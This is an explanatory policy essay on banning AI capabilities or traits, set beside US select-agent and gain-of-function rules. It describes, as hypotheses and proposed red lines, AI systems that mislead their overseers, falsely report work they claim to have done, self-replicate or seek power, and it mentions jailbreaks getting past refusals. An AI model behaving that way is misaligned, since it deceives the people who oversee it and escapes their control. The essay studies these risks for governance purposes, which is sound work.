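# Can regulators ban specific AI capabilities or traits rather than whole systems?

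## What it means to ban a trait

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) regulates a product, or what people do with it. A smaller group of laws and proposals forbids something an AI system can do, or tends to do, while leaving other systems legal. Scientists and legislators have proposed bans on systems that help design weapons, improve themselves or deceive their overseers. The European Union already bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

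A *trait* is any property of a system or organism that a rule might single out. A *trait ban* forbids making, holding or supplying anything with a named trait, while similar things without it stay legal. Biology regulators adopted such bans first, with rules on dangerous microbes and on embryos that mix human and animal cells. Banning a whole class of systems also removes the useful ones, and punishing misuse leaves the dangerous ones available. A trait ban would remove only the dangerous systems, provided that someone can define the dangerous trait and tell which systems have it.

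*Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. It describes a model as the core software, a set of parameters that produces text or images, and a system as the product around it, including the interface, data connections and guardrails. A company can change the system without changing the model, for instance by adding a filter.

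### One model under six kinds of rule

Imagine a subscription chat model that writes code and answers chemistry questions. It refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent, but expert testers who work on it for a week can get a usable answer. In about three in a thousand ordinary conversations, it lies to the user about work it claims to have done. Whether the model is legal depends on what the rule targets.

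| Target | What the rule forbids | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Supplying any chat model above a stated amount of training compute (the calculation that goes into training) | Illegal if it is over the figure, however harmless |
| Use | Using AI to plan a chemical attack | Legal; a customer who plans one commits the offence |
| Output | Producing or publishing nerve-agent instructions | Legal until the text appears, then a breach each time |
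| Capability | Supplying a model that can guide a novice to a nerve agent | Illegal, because the testers got their answer |
| Propensity | Supplying a model that lies to users in more than one conversation in a thousand | Illegal, until retraining brings the rate down |
| Research | Running experiments meant to raise a model's skill with chemical weapons | Legal if the skill was a by-product of general training |

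Rules on whole systems usually rest on a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the trait the drafters care about. Proxies become less accurate as technology changes. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

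Rules on AI outputs tend to apply to whoever distributes the material. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 resolution of Brazil's electoral court covers the distributor of synthetic campaign material but not the developer of the model that made it.

The two terms people most often confuse are capability and propensity. A *capability* is something a system can do when someone tries hard to make it, an effort testers call *elicitation*. A *propensity* is what a system tends to do in ordinary conditions, measured as a frequency. The imagined model has the chemical capability but almost no propensity to use it. Any model that can write a convincing villain is capable of lying, so only a rule about how often models lie would separate the honest ones from the rest.

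*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats the two as separate promises that the United States might make to rival states worried about a decisive American lead. Under the first, its AI systems would lack the capabilities that could produce such a lead. These capabilities may emerge on their own as systems improve generally, so developers would have to actively remove or suppress them. Under the second, the systems might have the capabilities but would decline to use them even when their own operator asked, which is a much stricter requirement than behaving well in ordinary use.

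The company selling the imagined model would probably argue that its refusals should count as compliance. Refusals are a *safeguard*, a measure that blocks the use of a capability without removing it, so whoever drafts a capability ban has to decide whether safeguards satisfy it. Safeguards can hardly be enough for an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone can run the model and modify it to remove the refusals.

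The same harm can also fall under two kinds of rule at once, each with a different defendant. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses impersonation as an example. A *use ban* forbids a purpose or practice regardless of what the system can do, so the model may be capable of mimicking a person, but anyone who directs it to do so commits an offence. Under a design rule, the system must never pass itself off as human, even when instructed to, and the developer must make that hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

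### The proposed red lines

Most proposals for trait bans are called *red lines*, limits that their supporters regard as absolute. The best-known early list came from the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the group presented its list to senior Chinese officials on the second day.

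IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five limits:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
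- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

The wording mixes different kinds of rule. The limits on self-copying, cyberattack and deception cover capabilities, things no system should be "able" to do, while the limit on power-seeking covers conduct and so concerns a propensity. The weapons limit depends on *uplift*, how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools, so testers have to measure people's performance as well as the model's. The deception limit also protects the tests for all the other limits.

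The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to admit to world markets only countries whose rules pass an international audit. Developers would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will stay within the limits. The London meeting of 2026 shifted the emphasis to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its priorities include protecting infrastructure, hardening safeguards and building capacity for evaluation, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The London signatories expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, which may explain why they turned to defence.

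The second list, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is looser and has far more signatories, including more than 300 prominent figures. Civil society groups launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, asking governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported at the time that staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed but their chief executives had not.

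The campaign endorses no particular red line. Its organisers offer ten examples, six on uses (such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI) and four on "behaviours". They explain the word as what AI systems can do, but elsewhere in the debate it means what systems actually do, so it can refer to either a capability or a propensity. The four examples also forbid different acts. The one on weapons of mass destruction prohibits the *deployment* of a system that helps to develop them, while the one on self-replication prohibits both *development* and deployment. A laboratory could therefore build the first kind of system and keep it in-house, but could not build the second.

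The campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. Volker Türk was still calling for agreed red lines that September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). At the Security Council, he spoke of common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These measures would at most lay the groundwork for a ban.

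### Bans and triggers

A *threshold* is a stated level of a trait at which a duty or a ban begins. In AI law so far, it is usually a duty. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it adversarially and report serious incidents, but can still sell it.

Company commitments can look stricter than they are. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a developer with good enough safeguards may proceed. OpenAI's own policy goes further for models with a critical level of cyberattack capability. The company undertakes to "halt further development", but only until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places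 such thresholds in a tradition that includes the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as requiring prohibition rather than management. The Seoul pledge also describes some risks as intolerable, but it lets developers manage them.

### Acting before harm or after it

Courts normally punish misuse after it happens, but a capability ban allows testers to check a model before release, when it has not yet hurt anyone.

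A ban that names only the final catastrophe gives up this advantage. Some campaigners would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, published in September 2025, argues that a regulator could prove a breach of such a ban only after the damage, when nobody would be left to enforce it. A regulator might try to apply the ban in advance, because "could lead to extinction" is a forecast, but experts disagree widely on that forecast and a court would have nothing to measure.

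The lawyer proposes banning measurable precursors. European data protection law already does something similar, since a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody has broken in. Nuclear agreements use thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. For AI, the lawyer suggests autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, but only as illustrations. The penalties would have to be severe, because companies treat ordinary fines as a business cost and go as far as any rule allows, as multinationals do with tax.

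The argument against outcome definitions seems right, but the nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. Inspectors use the plutonium figure to plan their checks, and officials use the missile figure in export licensing, so both work more like triggers than bans. They also rest on well-understood physics, and AI has no comparable unit of measurement. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivates it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the nature of the dangerous properties is still disputed, and that these properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Waiting for a settled definition may therefore take too long, but a precise rule written early may target the wrong thing.

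### Three questions for any trait ban

A ban on a trait raises three questions: whether drafters can define the trait, whether anyone can test that a system has it or lacks it, and whether a government can enforce the ban. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a December 2025 meeting in London where 76 experts assessed possible red lines on similar grounds, including clarity of definition, difficulty of measurement and political feasibility.

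The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of one of its expert councils, offers three criteria for banning a behaviour. The behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the ban should apply in the same way everywhere. The council members applied these criteria to nine candidates and conceded that several fall short. Defamation and discrimination don't meet the third criterion because the law on both varies by country. Giving advice on weapons of mass destruction is clearly unacceptable, but it is not well defined, because what counts as effective advice depends on who is asking and what they already know.

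The OECD post suggests starting with behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This method suits self-replication because it involves identifiable actions. It works poorly for power-seeking, since a system that asks for more computing power to finish its user's task may be doing nothing wrong.

One successful test proves that a model has a capability, but even a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers were not good enough. The OECD post says that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given line, and that they should therefore redesign them. If they cannot prove it, a strict trait ban that puts the burden of proof on the developer would operate, for now, as a ban on large language models in general, which a trait ban was meant to avoid.

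Enforcement needs someone with the power to inspect companies, penalties that companies fear, and governments that will not exempt themselves. Participants at the London meeting expected states and companies to invoke national security. They also expected some companies to threaten to withdraw services from countries with strict rules.

### What governments have forbidden so far

Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Brazil, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 127 prohibitions bearing on general-purpose AI, counting guidance and unpassed bills as well as law in force. Of these, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, or about five. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions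 come from the Emirates.

The sample leaves out the United States, China and all military law, and the study warns against generalising from it. American state legislatures seem to take the same approach, though. The International Center for Law & Economics found that most of their AI bills do not regulate how anyone builds a system.

More than half of the 127 prohibitions, including 27 of the 39 absolute bans, do not specify who would detect a breach. Governments worried about the same danger also write different rules. To address loss of human control, Emirati ethics texts forbid systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, New South Wales asks for a kill switch and limits on self-replication, and India wants a human to approve critical actions.

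None of the 127 prohibitions has a capability threshold. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

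## Select agent rules: control by a list of named organisms

The Federal Select Agent Program controls the microbes and toxins that the United States government considers most dangerous. It took its present form under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must first register, except for a few groups such as diagnostic laboratories.

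Congress wanted to control a trait, the potential to threaten public health severely. Under the 2002 act, the health secretary, rather than each laboratory, decides which organisms have that potential and publishes a list of their names as a proxy for the trait. A laboratory only has to know which organisms it has.

### How an agent gets onto the list

The secretary must consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else that seems appropriate. The secretary must also review the list at least every two years. In its latest full review, published in the Federal Register (2024), CDC split these criteria into more specific ones, including the death rate, stability in air, ease of production and the burden on hospitals.

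The health rules are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The August 2026 text, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, lists 36 entries that concern human health alone, from Ebolavirus to ricin, and eight more that threaten both people and animals, including anthrax and Nipah virus. APHIS keeps further lists for plants and livestock, which it revised in parallel in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024). Officials mark the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm as "Tier 1" and apply stricter security rules to them.

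Officials use expert judgement about traits to decide what belongs on the list, so laboratories do not have to make those decisions again. CDC moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 because it spreads between people and kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of those infected. Nine of the ten people who commented opposed the change, mostly because they saw no reason to treat Nipah differently from similar viruses. CDC left four hantaviruses off the list because they rarely spread from person to person and are hard to grow.

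### What registration involves

A certificate of registration covers one site, named agents and stated activities, and lasts at most three years. Each organisation appoints a Responsible Official, who must be physically present and ensure compliance. The Attorney General vets that official and everyone else with access to the agents. Section 175b of the federal criminal code bars some people, such as fugitives, from access. Federal officials may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 8,902 people had active assessments that year and 18 were refused access.

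The rules require more security for more dangerous agents. A site with Tier 1 agents needs at least three barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay intruders until they arrive. For smallpox, the rules require four barriers, and staff who work unescorted need a Top Secret clearance.

CDC or APHIS must approve each transfer beforehand, and both sender and recipient must normally be registered for that agent. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and report any package that is more than 48 hours late. Laboratories record where they store each agent, who moves it and who enters the room. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy these records.

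Officials can suspend or revoke a registration, and the health department's Inspector General can impose fines. Under section 175b, knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten for someone on the barred list. Prosecutors don't have to show that the holder meant any harm or that anyone got hurt.

In 2024, the program had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors, and the missing material was recovered in the ninth. Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory.

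These figures cover only registered organisations. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a federal notice, mentions at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at unregistered sites since 2003. Some samples belonged to scientists who had left, and others were labelled with obsolete names. CDC and APHIS have proposed a standard form for reporting such discoveries.

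### Where the list becomes a rule about traits

A species name can cover both deadly and harmless strains, and a toxin's danger depends on the amount. The regulation therefore includes several provisions based on what an agent can do.

One of them lets the health secretary exclude a weakened strain that no longer poses a severe threat, if a laboratory applies and supplies the evidence. For certain laboratory-made coronaviruses, the Federal Select Agent Program asks for a documented history of not causing disease and for specific mutations known to weaken the virus (*Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses*). If anyone later restores or increases an excluded strain's ability to cause disease, the full rules apply again. The exclusion therefore depends on a trait, although officials grant it strain by strain and publish the results as another list.

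The rules set threshold amounts for toxins. A researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but must still check and document the recipient before transferring any. In the 2024 rule, CDC doubled the limit for conotoxins, a group of snail toxins, to 200 milligrams. The agency relied on Department of Homeland Security models of how much an attacker would need and on a comparison of lethal doses with those of other listed toxins. The entry defines conotoxins by a structural pattern, so it covers variants that nobody has named.

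The regulation forbids laboratories from doing certain experiments, or keeping the products, without prior approval. Laboratories need approval to make a listed agent resistant to a drug if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. They also need approval to create DNA carrying the genes for listed toxins above a stated level of lethality. Both rules restrict traits, but only for listed agents and toxins, so neither applies to a scientist who makes an unlisted bacterium resistant to antibiotics.

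The entry closest to a trait ban dates from November 2021. The virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak was already on the list, but SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19, was not and still isn't. CDC worried that someone might combine the two into a virus that spreads like SARS-CoV-2 and is as harmful as the older virus. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) therefore added chimeras of the two, meaning any virus that results from deliberately changing SARS-CoV-2 to include genetic material for the older virus's "virulence factors", the features that help it cause disease.

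This wording describes a method and a function, with no species name for the result. CDC acted without prior public comment, partly because it could not predict how infectious or virulent such viruses would be. It gave examples of virulence factors but no complete list, and asked the public which ones would make SARS-CoV-2 more dangerous. Laboratories therefore had to judge for themselves whether a given gene counted as a virulence factor, a kind of judgement that the list normally makes unnecessary. The word "deliberate" also seems to exclude an identical virus that arose naturally.

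Six months after the entry took effect, no laboratory had asked to register such a virus, according to CDC (2022). The rule may have deterred the work, or perhaps nobody had planned to do it, so it is hard to tell how well the entry works.

### Why names are easy to apply, and what they miss

Laboratories can usually identify a species with a standard test. An inspector can check a freezer's contents against an inventory, and a court can decide whether someone held anthrax without hearing experts argue about how dangerous the sample was. Species also change slowly enough for a review every two years to be useful. AI models have no equivalent of a species, since a developer can retrain a model and release it under another name within days.

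Even a list of named organisms is hard to apply when tests can't distinguish what is listed from what is excluded. Monkeypox virus has two main variants, and the rules exclude the milder one, clade II, but a laboratory must identify which variant it holds to use the exclusion. During the 2022 outbreak, the available diagnostic tests could not tell the variants apart, so the program treated any sample of unknown type as a select agent. CDC later dropped a plan to list only the more dangerous variant by name, partly for this reason.

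CDC has also put ease of enforcement ahead of accuracy. In 2024 it agreed that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin don't meet the standard for Tier 1, although the toxin does. It kept both in Tier 1 anyway, because two sets of security rules for such closely related material would have been hard for laboratories to apply and for inspectors to check.

The list also omits some dangerous organisms that already have names. One commenter asked why it leaves out H2N2 influenza, the subtype that caused the 1957 pandemic. CDC replied that it would keep assessing possible additions but made no change, so a virus known for decades to be dangerous stayed outside the rules.

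The rules cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, as well as genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus. They generally don't cover an unlisted organism that someone has made more dangerous. It can also be unclear when a heavily altered agent no longer counts as the listed one. A commenter asked CDC to cover anything sufficiently similar to an Ebolavirus, whether natural or artificial. CDC answered that the rules apply to any virus classified as a member of the genus, so coverage depends on how taxonomists classify the virus.

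An entirely new organism has no name to put on a list. Another commenter asked the program to consider overseeing the genetic parts that someone could use to build a select agent. CDC accepted that building dangerous agents synthetically is getting easier and promised to study the risk further, but did not change the rule.

### The 2010 report on predicting danger from genes

A federal advisory board on biosecurity had raised these problems in 2006. Companies were learning to make whole genomes to order, and natural variation and genetic engineering were blurring the boundaries between named organisms. The board proposed that experts consider replacing the names with properties predicted from an organism's genetic sequence, such as its ability to cause disease. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) set out to identify the scientific advances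 this would require.

The committee concluded that such a system was impossible and would remain so for the foreseeable future. One difficulty is that "select agent" is a legal category. Some reasons for listing an organism are not biological properties, so no analysis of its genome could reveal them. For example, whether doctors have an effective vaccine depends on the state of medicine.

The biological traits were hardly more promising. A microbe's ability to cause disease, spread and survive outdoors depends on how it interacts with its host and surroundings, so predicting these traits would also require modelling those interactions. The traits also come in degrees and vary independently, so a deadly microbe may spread poorly. Even with perfect predictions, regulators would still have to decide where on each scale an organism becomes illegal.

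The committee judged that only experience with an agent could reliably show how hazardous it was. It thought predictions good enough for regulation might be decades away, and possibly more than a century. For now, a regulator trying to read an AI model's capabilities directly from its parameters would have a similar problem and would have to test the model instead.

The report also opposed any research programme aimed specifically at predicting the traits of select agents, because a tool that could recognise a dangerous genome would also help someone design one.

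Classifying a sequence is easier than predicting what it does, and the committee thought it could be done with existing technology. For each listed agent, experts would draw up a minimum set of genetic parts and collect examples of each part from the agent and its closest harmless relatives. Software would then check how many of the parts a new sequence contained and how closely each matched. A sequence that passed both tests would legally count as the agent, whether or not it could produce a working pathogen. A company filling a DNA order would then have a definite procedure to follow, which the committee called a "brighter line".

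The committee described a "yellow flag" system for sequences that might be dangerous but don't belong to any listed agent. Scientists would keep a shared database, add experimental evidence as it arrived, and flag the sequences that reviewers found worrying. The flags would have no legal force, so reviewers could update them faster than regulators could change a regulation.

The committee had not studied the costs of either system, so it recommended neither. It did recommend that regulators define clearly what each name on the list covers, and it supported ranking the listed agents by risk. An executive order issued as the committee was finishing its work led to the Tier 1 category. The classification scheme would make the list more precise, but it would still miss a dangerous organism unlike any known one.

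### Genome models and DNA screening since 2010

Prediction has advanced faster than the committee expected, at least for simple cases. AI models trained on many natural sequences can now predict the shapes of most proteins and often the effects of mutations. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using genome models to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the roughly 300 designs worked.

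That result makes a century-long wait look unlikely, but the researchers still had to build and test their designs to learn which ones worked. Predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do in people is much harder, because the outcome also depends on the human body and on contact between people. The committee's worry about design seems well founded. The developers of Evo 2, a leading genome model, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data for safety reasons.

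DNA companies have put a version of the classification idea into practice. Since late 2010, voluntary federal guidance has asked them to compare orders with the sequences of listed agents and to look into the customer when they find a match. A 2023 revision added other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, much as the yellow flags would have done. A 2024 framework tied federal research funding to buying from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

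Screening of this kind assumes that dangerous sequences resemble known dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested that assumption in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI design tools to rewrite toxins and other harmful proteins. Screening software missed many of the new versions, but caught most of them after it was updated. The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. Still, if a protein can keep its function while its sequence changes, a rule based on similarity will need constant updating.

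### The cost to research

Scientists mainly complain that the program discourages work on the diseases it covers. When CDC listed the SARS virus in 2012, Akst reported in *Cranking Up Biosecurity* that the change could hamper research. The National Research Council accepted the general point and warned that overly burdensome rules could make the public less safe in the long run.

The best-documented case is *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that mainly infect livestock and occasionally people. Three species were among the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC in 2024. Scientists, vets and farming groups argued that the rules held back better tests and vaccines and kept young researchers out of the field. They said ranchers were suffering as a result, because existing tests produced false positives. The bacteria are also common around the world, so a terrorist would not need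 an American laboratory to get them.

When CDC first asked about changes to the list in 2020, 325 of 335 comments supported removing one or more of the three *Brucella* species. CDC removed all three in January 2025, citing low mortality, rare spread between people and effective treatment. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025), the virus that causes African horse sickness and a plant pathogen were removed at the same time. Removing *Brucella* took nearly five years from the first call for comments, whereas CDC added the coronavirus chimeras on the day it published the rule.

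APHIS defended the rules as effective but conceded to critics that they "limit the amount and types of research that can be done" on treatments and other countermeasures. The comments on *Brucella* came largely from people who would benefit from its removal from the list, so they show that the burden exists but don't measure how much research was lost.

CDC's estimates suggest that new registrants bear most of the cost. In 2021 it calculated that a laboratory already in the program would spend about $67 on paperwork to add the new chimeras. A medium-sized research institute registering for the first time would spend about $79,000 in its first year, with a range for new registrants from $41,000 to more than $900,000. The estimate for new registrants is rough because it is a 2005 figure adjusted for inflation, but a gap that large would help explain why few new researchers enter a regulated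 field.

CDC rejects some complaints about burden. One commenter wanted the more dangerous monkeypox variant removed from the list because listing it could slow diagnosis and strain poorer clinics. CDC replied that diagnostic laboratories are already exempt if they secure, report and destroy positive samples, and that it needed more data before removing the virus.

Another critic wanted to replace the list with a tiered system based on risk, arguing that the list cannot deal with unknown or engineered threats. CDC answered that it already considers how easily an agent spreads, that it may add more tiers, and that the 2002 act requires it to keep a list. Congress has not tied federal research policy to a list in the same way, and in 2026 that policy moved towards judging experiments by their possible outcomes. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports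 that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the new policy's wording is too vague.

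## Gain-of-function research: a ban defined by outcomes

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is routine, and the term came from policy debates rather than science, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The controversy concerns the small share of experiments that could make a dangerous microbe spread more easily or cause worse disease. Since July 2026, United States policy has barred federal funding for these experiments. The policy identifies them by what they might produce instead of listing microbes, so it is closer to a true trait ban than the select agent rules are.

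### From the ferret experiments to the 2026 policy

In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed nearly half of the people with confirmed infections, although those are mostly severe cases. It has never spread efficiently from person to person. Fouchier's team wanted to know which mutations could allow it to do so, so that surveillance laboratories could watch for them.

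*Fauci hearing fact-check*, by the physician and journalist Céline Gounder, describes how the team built three mutations into the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times while it adapted. As few as five mutations seemed to be enough for airborne spread. The new virus killed ferrets that received large doses into the windpipe, but none of those that caught it through the air. It had clearly become more transmissible, but nobody could say how dangerous it would be to people.

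Flu researchers paused this kind of work voluntarily in January 2012. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, sent stop letters to 14 universities. The Congressional Research Service later could not determine with certainty which of the 36 projects first identified had paused. The government has rewritten the rule several times since.

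| Rule | What it covered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Ended in December 2017 |
| 2017 framework | Laboratory-enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Four projects reached department-level review in over seven years |
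| 2024 policy | Work that could create a pandemic threat by increasing a pathogen's spread or severity, or by helping it escape existing immunity | Due to start on 6 May 2025, but never did |
| Executive Order 14292, 5 May 2025 | Work that could have significant societal consequences and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes | Suspended federal funding and ordered a new policy within 120 days |
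| Policy of 20 July 2026 | The same outcomes, plus work with a substantial risk of producing them | Replaced all the earlier policies |

The 2017 framework was narrow. It never covered viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine production. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ever built a review process. Of the four projects it received, three went ahead with changes and one got no funding, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by Gounder. According to Reason (2025), however, the review panel let almost everything through unchanged.

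Reason's more serious criticism is that funding agencies decided for themselves which experiments needed review. NIH funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that the panel never saw. NIH maintained that the definition excluded this work.

### The Boston University virus

A dispute in 2022 exposed other weaknesses in the framework. Researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the rest of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus to learn whether the spike was the reason Omicron caused milder disease. The combined virus killed 80 percent of infected mice, compared with 100 percent for the original virus and none for Omicron. The researchers used mice bred to be highly vulnerable, so these death rates are a poor guide to how deadly the virus would be in people.

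The university argued that the experiment had made the original virus less deadly. Critics compared the result with Omicron, then the dominant variant, and argued that the team had made a mild virus deadlier. Both sides described the mouse data correctly, but the framework did not specify which virus to use as the baseline.

It was also unclear whether SARS-CoV-2 was virulent enough to fall under the framework. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but did enormous damage because it spreads easily. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in October that a federal advisory board had drafted a proposal to extend reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates.

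The third dispute was over funding. The university said it didn't need federal approval because it had paid for the experiment with its own money and used NIH grants only for supporting tools. Officials at the NIH institute that supports the laboratory said they would have wanted to discuss the work beforehand.

The advisory board finished its report in January 2023 and called the definitions "too narrow". It recommended covering pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible or at least moderately virulent, without requiring both, and ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. The 2024 policy adopted these changes. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules since the ferret experiments, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public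 would learn about risky projects under it.

President Trump's executive order overrode that policy the day before it was due to start. The order required a replacement within 120 days, by September 2025, but it arrived more than ten months late. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that in the meantime it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

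### The two-part test

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research with two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
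- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

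A 2012 federal policy on research open to misuse listed almost the same seven outcomes, but applied them to only 15 named agents and toxins. The 2026 policy drops the names and covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing. This solves the main problem with the select agent list, because the new policy covers new microbes from the start.

The first condition therefore applies to a huge amount of ordinary biology. None of the outcomes has a minimum size, so a slight gain in stability counts just as a hundredfold rise in transmissibility does. Read literally, the policy even treats a virus that infects only bacteria as a biological agent, since bacteria are living organisms. Researchers who use such viruses to treat infections often alter which bacteria the viruses attack, which changes their host range.

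The policy separates dangerous experiments from routine ones almost entirely by the second condition, which has no measurable threshold, such as a number of deaths or a dollar amount of losses. It defines significant consequences as "substantially" negative effects on areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. Its examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

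Under the new wording, Boston University's combined virus meets the first condition whichever strain it is compared with. It was better than the original strain at escaping immunity from vaccines, and it was deadlier to mice than Omicron. The old argument about the baseline therefore matters less. Experts would probably disagree instead about whether the virus could have done serious damage in a population that already had widespread immunity.

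### How likely an outcome has to be

Since nobody can be sure what an experiment will produce, the policy also sorts research by how likely it is to produce a listed outcome. The government will not fund research that aims at such an outcome or carries a substantial risk of it. Research that "could potentially" produce one is classed as *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after an independent review. Research falls into either category only if it could also cause significant harm to society.

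Under the policy's definitions, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, though an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy does not define "substantial risk" or attach a percentage to either phrase. An experiment with a one-in-ten chance of making a virus more transmissible could reasonably fall into either category, so it could be banned or merely reviewed.

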